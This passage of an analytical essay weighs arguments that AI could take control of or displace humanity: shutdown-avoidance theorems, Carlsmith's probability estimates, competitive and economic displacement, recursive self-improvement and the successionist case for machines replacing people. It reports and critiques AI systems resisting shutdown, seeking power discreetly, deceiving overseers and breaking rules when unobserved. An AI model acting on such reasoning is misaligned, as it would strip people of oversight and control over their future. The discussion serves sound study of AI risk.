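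A defender can reply that any sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it also undermines the original calculation. If similar outcomes get similar rewards, counting outcomes no longer gives the probability that continuing is best. In the first example, that probability would fall from 3/4 to 1/2 if the three outcomes beyond shutdown always had equal rewards.

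Training makes the rewards even less like independent draws. Developers choose the tasks, reward the behaviour they want, inspect the results and train again, and they can reward a system for stopping when told to. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that learned behaviour is rarely optimal.

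Another difficulty is that a trained system may not aim at reward. The reward signal changes the system during training, and what the system comes to pursue depends on what it has learned. A child praised for sharing may come to care about sharing, praise, or neither.

Turner himself now thinks that the first paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the trained agent's target. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he had already called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the alignment properties people want from a transformative AI. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argues that there is no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without anyone setting them a large-scale task. He still worries about people who turn such models into agents and set them such tasks, and about misuse by states. He also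 still considers the mathematics informative about agents that choose between actions by their outcomes. The theorems support the claim that if such an agent had more or less arbitrary goals, it would probably resist shutdown, but they don't establish whether training produces such agents.

Defenders of the argument say that machines could end up with goals their developers did not intend, partly because developers often reward something slightly different from what they want. In an example that Thorstad cites, an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also turn out wrong in new situations even when the reward was right. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Punishing a system whenever it seeks power may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from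 a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that power-seeking often leads to results that developers reward, so the system may only learn to seek power discreetly.

Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, and that no recorded case comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives every living person tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do so, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that a capable system need not take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about the system's goals, because a machine with quite different goals could give the same answer, and Thorstad grants that such a machine might have an incentive to deceive people. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept that a trained system's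 goals are not random and still hold that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. How systems act when they have an opportunity to overstep their limits, which a later section covers, is more direct evidence of their goals than what they say.

### How far "likely" is from "necessary"

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, cautiously states the conclusion that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are *likely* to engage in dangerous power-seeking. Carlsmith spells out the assumptions and gives each a probability, taking the earlier ones as true. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

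| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
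| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result in 2021 was thus about 5 per cent. He treated no premise as certain and considered two of them more likely to be false than true. Someone who accepted his figures would have to reject the claim that machines must take control, but also take seriously a one-in-twenty chance that they permanently disempower nearly everyone within about fifty years.

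The figures are subjective, and Carlsmith calls them unstable. His low and high estimates for each premise gave totals ranging from about 1 to about 40 per cent. In May 2022 he added that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. A reader who regarded the first two premises as already true would get about 10 per cent from Carlsmith's original figures for the remaining four.

Breaking the argument into many premises can lower the overall probability estimate, because people are reluctant to assign very high probabilities and may underestimate how much one premise supports the next. Carlsmith also points out that the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He admits a possible bias in the other direction, since most of the people he discusses these issues with already worry about them.

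He gives the fifth premise only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage is far from the disempowerment of everyone, and serious failures could lead governments and companies to change course before anything worse happened. Accidents contributed to a reduction in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have refrained from cloning human beings. But there might be too little time to respond if AI capabilities grew very quickly, and a misaligned system might behave well for years until it could safely stop.

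Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the idea that the failure of any one link in such a chain would avert disaster. They reply that AI already does harm, and that even a benign machine is a disaster in the wrong hands. Both points are true, but present harms and human misuse are different dangers from a machine taking control. If a link fails, the argument that machines would take control fails too, even if disaster could still come in other ways, such as a gradual displacement of people that no machine intends.

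### Whether taking control requires a drive to dominate

A common objection is that the argument attributes human psychology to machines. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to dominate. They argue that people have that drive because their ancestors had to compete for survival, mates and rank, and that machines, which have no such history, will lack it unless somebody builds it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve a goal, and that it does not supply the goal of subjugating others.

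Pinker's distinction is essentially the orthogonality thesis, so he and Bostrom agree on this point. They disagree about instrumental convergence. A machine whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though it gets no satisfaction from power. Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to the charge of anthropomorphism, and their small agents avoid shutdown without having any instincts.

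This answers the claim that only an evolved drive could lead to a takeover, but LeCun and Pinker are still right that if a machine has no inherited craving for status or survival, any tendency to seek power has to come from its goals and training, which people have some influence over. LeCun has also said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. However, designers can't tell whether a safeguard has worked or has only taught the system to hide the behavior it was meant to prevent. It is also unclear how much of the human drive for status and survival a machine would pick up from learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

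The cognitive scientist James McClelland asks whether a machine that could pursue its own goals would necessarily turn on its creators. His essay, *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which a humanoid robot deceives and exploits people. He thinks a machine might need some autonomy to make discoveries, for instance to decide that something puzzling deserves an explanation, but not the kind that sets it against its makers. People's own goals are not purely selfish. Soldiers and the health workers who fight contagious diseases, for example, often put the collective good above their personal ambitions. McClelland worries more about people who use AI for bad ends than about autonomous machines, and he is cautiously optimistic that people can build systems with prosocial goals, including encouraging human autonomy.

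McClelland gives good reason to doubt that a machine with goals of its own must become an enemy, but his examples do less to show that it would be safe. Soldiers who serve a cause greater than themselves can do terrible things for it, and a machine devoted to human welfare might conclude that it could serve people better if they could no longer interfere. The goal of encouraging human autonomy is more promising, because a machine that gave it enough weight would have a reason not to take control even when control would be useful. Such a machine would resemble Thorstad, who leaves the bank alone although he could use the money. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably developers can give a machine this goal, and how much weight the goal would keep when the machine had a great deal to gain.

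### Whether intelligence brings power

The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes another objection, that power does not generally come from intelligence, because the most intelligent people are not the most powerful. Heads of government, for example, are seldom leading physicists. Power over people also depends on money, office, weapons, loyalty and luck, and a machine would start with none of these.

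However, comparisons among people are a poor guide here. All human beings think at roughly the same speed with roughly the same kind of brain, and small differences in ability may well matter less than birth or luck. Carlsmith points out that a computer need not share the brain's physical limits, and that software is far easier to copy than a brain. A machine that was brilliant at physics but poor at dealing with people might remain powerless, but his definition of the relevant systems also includes skill in strategy and persuasion, which people sometimes use to gain an army or a fortune.

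Still, the objection shows that superior intelligence is not enough to take control. A machine without access to networks, money or equipment would need to persuade somebody to provide that access, and much of the world's infrastructure exists to serve human needs. People may remove much of this obstacle themselves by giving AI systems accounts, tools and authority to make them more useful. How much power a machine could gain would then depend partly on its abilities and partly on how much access and authority people had given it before anyone noticed a problem.

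### What follows from the lack of a guarantee

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent control, people will not necessarily lose it. Nobody can guarantee that a dam will never burst, yet many dams hold until engineers replace them. To conclude that control will eventually fail, one also needs a claim about how the risk changes over time.

If the chance of an irrecoverable failure is 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one such failure over a thousand years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the period lengthens. A small but constant risk therefore supports Yampolskiy's argument. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year as people learn to build safer systems, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent, even though safety is not guaranteed in any year.

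Nobody knows which pattern superintelligence would follow. Experience might reduce the risk, while increasing capability or a growing number of systems might raise it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy argue that people should prepare for the worst because they cannot predict how fast AI will advance or how it will fail, and stress that people can still prepare for something that is hard to predict. This approach is sensible when a mistake would be irreversible. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a strong reason to hesitate before building a superintelligence, but not a reason to believe that failure is certain.

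## The argument that competition would displace people

People could be displaced if firms, armies and governments do better when they rely on machines and their rivals have to keep up. Unlike the takeover argument, this one doesn't assume that any machine seeks power.

Kevin Warwick, a researcher in robotics and cybernetics, made an early version of this argument in his book *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought it all but inevitable that more intelligent machines would take over, and that people would soon become "merely an insignificant historical dot". In his account, businesses automate because it is profitable, and arms races push militaries to give robotic weapons more autonomy. The machines need not intend to take over at first. If some of them modify themselves toward a "will to survive", they will be the most likely to resist being switched off.

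John Durant, who reviewed the book for the *New Statesman*, answered that computers express human power, because people use them and not the other way round. Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, added that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled. Neither reply addresses the economic half of Warwick's case, in which no machines rebel, and the second would make people depend on machines even more. A harder objection for Warwick to answer is that the pressure to automate may not be strong enough to override what people want.

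### Selection without biology

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution by natural selection does not require genes, only three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population differ (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differences in fitness). Web browsers meet all three. Chrome added features that users wanted and spread, while Internet Explorer became slow and insecure and died out. Microsoft's replacement for it runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

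AI agents would easily meet the conditions. Companies will adapt them to different tasks, developers will build new versions from old designs and data, and users will copy whatever works best. To show which traits would spread, Hendrycks compares an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner. An agent that is hard to remove because daily operations depend on it will outlast one that is easy to switch off. He calls such agents selfish in the sense that a cuckoo is selfish, because their behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

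The three conditions show that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. Breeders have selected dogs and cattle for thousands of years, mostly making them tamer. If customers could tell an honest agent from a deceptive one, many would buy the honest one. A large enough fine would also cancel the profit from breaking the law. The argument is strongest where buyers can't check what an agent does, or where they keep the gains while someone else bears the harm, as with pollution. Hendrycks anticipates part of this, noting that an agent that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is.

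He also uses "selfish" very broadly, saying that an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job is often behaving selfishly. The same definition would cover a power loom, and it makes an ordinary economic loss sound like a defect in the machine.

As evidence that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks cites the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not intended or foreseen, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Developers gave up transparency for performance at each step, although transparency is only one part of safety. Hendrycks does not regard the outcome as fixed, since he accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart the selection.

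### A growth advantage, round by round

A small example shows how such a process could run. Suppose that firms that hand their decisions to machines produce 1 per cent of an industry's output, and that firms run by people produce the other 99 per cent. In every round, the machine-run firms grow by 10 per cent relative to the rest. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1/99 and increases by a factor of 1.1 each time, so they are equal when

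1.1ⁿ = 99, or n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The machine-run share is about 9 per cent after 24 rounds, half after 48 and 99 per cent after 96. The change would be easiest to stop in the early rounds, but it is also hardest to notice then, because the share rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the first round, compared with more than two points a round near the middle.

No manager in this example changes her mind, and the firms run by people may even grow while their share falls. The shift would be faster if some of these firms copied their rivals.

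The result depends heavily on what "10 per cent faster" means. If ordinary firms grow by 2 per cent a round and machine-run firms by 2.2 per cent, the machine-run firms' growth rate is also 10 per cent higher, but they need about 2,350 rounds to reach half. At one round a year, that is about 2,350 years instead of a working lifetime.

A rule that removes the growth advantage, perhaps by taxing away the extra profit or requiring a person to approve each decision, changes the factor from 1.1 to 1. If the rule takes effect after 24 rounds, the machine-run share stays at 9 per cent. The share falls only if the rule puts machine-run firms at a disadvantage. A rule in one country does not stop the spread in another. The advantage could also fade without any rule, for example if machines profit mainly by exploiting slower rivals and those rivals disappear.

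### How societies could stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It calls an economy, a state or a culture aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also stay aligned because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters at least as much, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

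In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. People influence what the economy produces by spending money, which most of them earn by working. If machines did the work, firms would have less reason to produce what people need. Even the expectation of automation could speed this up, since few people will spend years learning to do work that a machine may soon do, and employers will have fewer skilled people to hire.

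The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and answer less to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would need its citizens even less, and it would have no soldiers or police who might refuse to obey.

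Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If machines write, recommend and eventually read most of what circulates, an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues give the minor example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, these ended up in the training data of later models, and it proved easy to get models from other companies to adopt the same personality.

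They distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than ever, but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure food, land or energy, because activities that serve machines outbid them. Either would be a loss of control if it lasted, and absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. Losing influence over one system can also weaken people's influence over others. Firms that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

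In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies interpret events and act on them, sometimes in advance. Depositors who expect a bank to fail, for example, can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. The expectation of very powerful AI might likewise set off mass movements and conflict before the technology arrives. Local opposition already caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to fall through in the first three months of 2026, according to press figures that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

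This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Jedlička's claim that the forecast leaves out meaningful opposition is less fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they would have to overcome pressure in several systems at once, perhaps under governments able to break up protests before they grow. Resistance could also backfire if each side in a conflict turned to machines to win. Still, the argument for gradual displacement depends on people missing many successive chances to change course, and Jedlička gives reason to think they would take some of them.

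### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one of them is better at everything, as long as each specialises in the work that requires it to give up the least other production.

Suppose that machine time costs $1 an hour, and that in an hour a machine can write twenty reports or cook two meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time each takes to cook a meal, the machine could write ten reports but the person only one, so the person should cook. Both the person and the machine's owner gain if the owner buys a meal from the person for $0.45. The owner saves half an hour of machine time worth $0.50, and the person earns nine times the $0.05 that a report would sell for.

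But a machine now does the person's hour of work for $0.50, so no employer has a financial reason to pay more than that. An eight-hour day therefore earns the person at most $4. If they need $3 for each hour worked to live, they need $24 a day. Both sides still benefit from trade, but the person cannot live on the wage alone. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point in general terms, and even the optimistic essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* concedes that guaranteed work may not pay enough to eat.

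The result depends on the price of machine time. If that time were scarce and cost $10 an hour, a machine-cooked meal would cost $5, and a person could earn a living by cooking. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a fourfold fall in computing costs each year, which would cut the cost of a task that needs $32 of computing today to $0.50 in three years. It also warns that more advanced systems may need far more computing, and that rivals, for example in cyber-defence, may use up any computing that becomes cheap. It is therefore safer to assume that machine labour will be cheap for tasks AI can already do than for those it may do later.

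Epoch AI models the effect on wages with a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where A is the level of technology, L labour and K capital. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. AGI that can replace people at every task acts like an enormous increase in L. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the wage falls by 84 per cent if labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage stays the same. But if production also needs a fixed amount of land, so that b is only 0.3, the wage falls by 37 per cent even when labour and capital grow together, unless technology improves by nearly 60 per cent to compensate.

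Wages then depend on whether innovation outpaces scarcity. The essay's author thinks innovation may stay ahead for many years, but not for ever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. He guesses a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. These estimates allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

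Rising wages in the meantime would not refute the argument that competition would displace people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that for given amounts of labour and capital, wages first rise as automation spreads, then fall steeply past a threshold. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives more reason for hope about physical work. In the economist Restrepo's model, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate the work, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero. But if perception and movement take vastly more computing than mathematics, people could keep physical jobs and a share of income for a very long time, though they would no longer make most of the economy's decisions.

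*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes a fear, common among engineers and investors, that people will "become obsolete like horses". *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that they will own the AIs and spend the gains on things that other people make. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says people may well go on preferring human athletes, entertainers and companions. But this preference may support few jobs, just as people still keep horses for pleasure but far fewer than before the car. No economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

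### Ownership and redistribution

The cook in the example is at least $20 a day short. That may be a small sum in an economy with so much cheap labour, and the cook could get it from shares in the machines or from the state. Anyone who owns enough machines would benefit from the same fall in wages that ruins people who live on wages alone.

Ownership does more to provide people with an income than to keep them in control. An owner's claim has value only while courts and police enforce it. If the owner's machines also choose the investments, faster than anyone can follow, the owner receives dividends from decisions made by somebody or something else. Such an owner could be comfortable but relatively disempowered.

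Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government that taxes its citizens' work depends on their productivity and cooperation. If citizens live on its payments instead, they depend on the government just when it needs them less. The danger is real, but it doesn't mean that redistribution must fail. Democracies already support many pensioners, who no longer work but still vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still rely on everyone else's work, and that a government that relied on nobody's work could weaken the vote. The form of the support therefore matters, because a payment that ministers can stop at will gives them more power over people than shares that people own outright. Such shares would be easier to obtain while employers and governments still need people.

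### Whether machines would keep people, and whether intelligence lasts

People might also survive because machines found them useful. Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, imagines a superintelligence that thinks of making people its servants while deceiving them into believing that the machines serve them. He points out that people already act like such servants when they build server farms and power stations, mine rare earths and put AI in charge of weapons, all quite cheaply. He adds that machines would do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet, so they would have little reason to fight over the Earth.

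Usefulness protects people only while they can do the work more cheaply than machines, a condition that also sets their wages. Stock, who does not expect doom, describes how this protection could end. In his scenario, robots learn over a century to do everything that people do, and homes, transport and commerce come to depend on AI. Then the superintelligence switches itself off, leaving people without the systems they depend on. Even before that, people who spent their days supplying machines would resemble Butler's domesticated humanity more than a species in charge of its future.

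Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether intelligent machines would last, arguing that nobody has shown that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces dangers of its own making. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because it sets whole lineages against a single species and picks lineages that lasted, while a great many unintelligent ones died out. Even if the comparison were sound, it would not reassure people. Klotz accepts that superior technology has often decided contests over decades and centuries. Firms and states compete on that timescale, so a machine civilisation might displace people first and destroy itself afterwards.

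### How much work has moved

Most of the evidence that machines are taking over work is reported by the companies that build them, and Cunningham and colleagues collect much of it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also report that a model called Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

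Counting lines of code doesn't measure their value, and a hundredfold rise from a very low level can still leave a small share. Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely, from 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers surveyed by METR to about 4 times among Anthropic's staff. People may also be poor judges of this. An influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, though with much weaker systems.

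AI has had much less visible effect outside the technology companies. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 paper, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These answers are self-reported as well, but executives have no obvious reason to understate the benefits of AI. The argument from competition requires firms that rely on machines to have a lasting growth advantage, and most firms do not yet report one. Firms can also use AI without handing it decisions, since a tool that lets an engineer produce more may leave the engineer in charge. However, the worked example shows that we should expect to notice little in the early rounds even if the argument is correct.

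### Whether AI research by AI sustains itself

The pace could change abruptly if AI systems improved their successors, as Good foresaw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people and automated tests could produce each new generation together, without any one program rewriting itself. But the growing use of AI in research does not show that sustained improvement of this kind is under way, because that would require each round to increase the capacity for the next.

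Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems alone are enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training computing. In their model this happens when

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1.

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third is about 6.5 if one measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher (the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

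The actual productivity gain seems to be smaller than 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. The gain is probably below 9 per cent, because the paper calls the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and because faster engineers still have to wait for experiments that need computing power.

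They call the calculation very rough and think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The acceleration might also be narrow at first, because AI could become much better at improving its scores in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, without improving as fast at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. Forecasts differ. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and a group of skilled forecasters 8 per cent, that the pace of growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028.

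Competition could displace people even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. In the example of the firms, a constant advantage was enough, without any acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration would mainly shorten the time voters, regulators and workers have to respond.

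## The argument that machines ought to succeed humanity

A small group of people would welcome humanity's displacement by machines under certain conditions, though most people would regard it as a disaster, whether it came by takeover or competition. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls this group "AI successionists" because they regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think it is wrong to hold machines back, or even to align them with human values, and they would hand over the world even if people went extinct.

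The argument is about what ought to happen, so whether it is sound doesn't depend on how easily people could stay in control or how likely machines are to replace them.

### From "mind children" to a "biological bootloader"

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents, while the machines explored the universe. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the claim that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves", and the hope that "the children of our minds" will flourish. The comparison makes replacement sound natural, since parents usually hope their children will outlive and outdo them, but parents don't usually think that children have a right to hasten their parents' deaths.

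In *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2001), the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued on moral grounds that humanity should let machines replace it. He claimed that evolution left people with tendencies toward cruelties such as rape, child abuse and racism, and that people could build robots with humanity's good qualities but without these tendencies. His argument assumes that builders can separate the good from the bad, although evolution also produced sympathy and parental love. People might also try to change the harmful tendencies, or the institutions that restrain them, before choosing to be replaced.

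Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI succession, not resist it. The abstract of another of his talks, *The future of AI*, describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

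Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who organises meetings on the subject, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". In a *Wired* report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, not humanity, decide how life develops from then on. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, Samuel heard him describe consciousness as a flame that humanity carries but something else might carry better. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

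Elon Musk's position is less clear. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Musk had used the same image as a warning in August 2014. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his hope that "we're not just the biological boot loader", and *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) gives the rest of the post in Spanish, which says that this was unfortunately becoming more likely. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

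Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) takes Musk's new post to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. Musk did not write that, and superintelligence could spread through the galaxy while people lived on. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) also describes him as still concerned about AI safety. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* had already concluded from an interview earlier in the year that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether people survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mother Jones' reading is therefore plausible, but one sentence on social media is not enough to establish what Musk meant.

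### The argument as premises

These writers give different reasons, but most of the reasons fit into one argument:

1. What matters is which minds exist and how their lives go, and not which species they belong to.
2. Machines could have far more of what makes minds valuable than people ever will.
3. People ought to bring about the most valuable future they can, even at their own expense.

Therefore people ought to hand the future over to such machines.

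The claim that species does not matter in itself is attractive, because pain felt by a visitor from another planet would count, whatever the visitor was made of. Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". If so, there is no common scale on which the machines' gain could outweigh humanity's loss. A successionist can reply that "someone" must include future beings, since otherwise it is hard to explain why people should care about the happiness of their descendants a thousand years from now, and that conscious machines may be among those beings.

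One can accept that species is irrelevant and still deny that minds are interchangeable. Parents who think every child matters equally would still refuse to exchange their own child for a more gifted one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which requires people to maximise value impartially, without giving special weight to existing people or to their own loved ones.

How much people would have to give up also depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, sorts views of extinction by superintelligence into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the way it comes about is bad, for example because people die in fear. Someone with this view might not object if everyone freely decided to have no children. On a further-loss view, extinction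 is also bad because of everything it would prevent from existing. Someone with this view might still accept succession if the loss that mattered was a long future full of knowledge and happiness, and machines could supply most of it.

### Whether the machines would be conscious, and live well

A machine might surpass people without being conscious, but then most of the reasons for wanting it to inherit the world would disappear. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes a machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It experiences nothing, makes no art, and does science only to improve its paperclip technology. If minds matter because of what they experience, the future this machine creates has no value, however intelligent the machine is.

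Some successionists might answer that they value something other than experience. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, speaks of faith in the universe's drive toward increasingly intelligent systems. An unconscious successor could be worthy on such a view, but it is unclear who would benefit from its existence. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession* also objects that some measures of complexity or disorder are highest for a uniform cloud of gas or a giant random matrix, and that people should distrust their mathematics if it ranks those as the most valuable things possible.

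Consciousness alone would not justify machines succeeding humanity, because conscious machines might suffer. Sutton expects future AI to learn from reward, but a system that learns from reward need not enjoy it. Machines that competed ruthlessly for computing power might be very intelligent but have very little happiness.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Let a future with people in charge be worth 1. Let a machine future be worth 1,000 if the machines are conscious and live well, −1,000 if they are conscious and suffer, and 0 if they are not conscious. If the chance of a good machine future is 10 per cent and the chance of a miserable one is 5 per cent, the expected value of handing over is

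1,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 50,

which is far better than 1. But if the chance of misery is 12 per cent, the result is 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.12) = −20. The vast number of machine minds, which successionists cite in favour of handing over, magnifies whichever of the two small chances is larger, and nobody knows which that is.

Suppose people could wait until they knew which kind of machine future they would get, and hand over only if it was the good one. With a 10 per cent chance of the good future, the expected value is 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 1 = 100.9, about twice the 50 in the favourable case. Waiting would be a mistake only if it reduced the value of the good future by more than half. A successionist could object that people may never find out, or may lose the ability to decide in the meantime. Still, someone who accepts all three premises has a strong reason not to hurry, because a handover to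 the wrong machines might be impossible to reverse.

### Replacement and merger

People might also change themselves into something posthuman. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label, which Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström have both written about, hides this possibility. Successionists want autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace people "like an invasive species". Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

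The argument that machines should succeed humanity often goes together with the idea of merging people with machines. Moravec described an operation in which a robot surgeon replaces a living brain, piece by piece, with a computer simulation of it. Sutton, quoted in Turing Post, expects that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors". At the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through.

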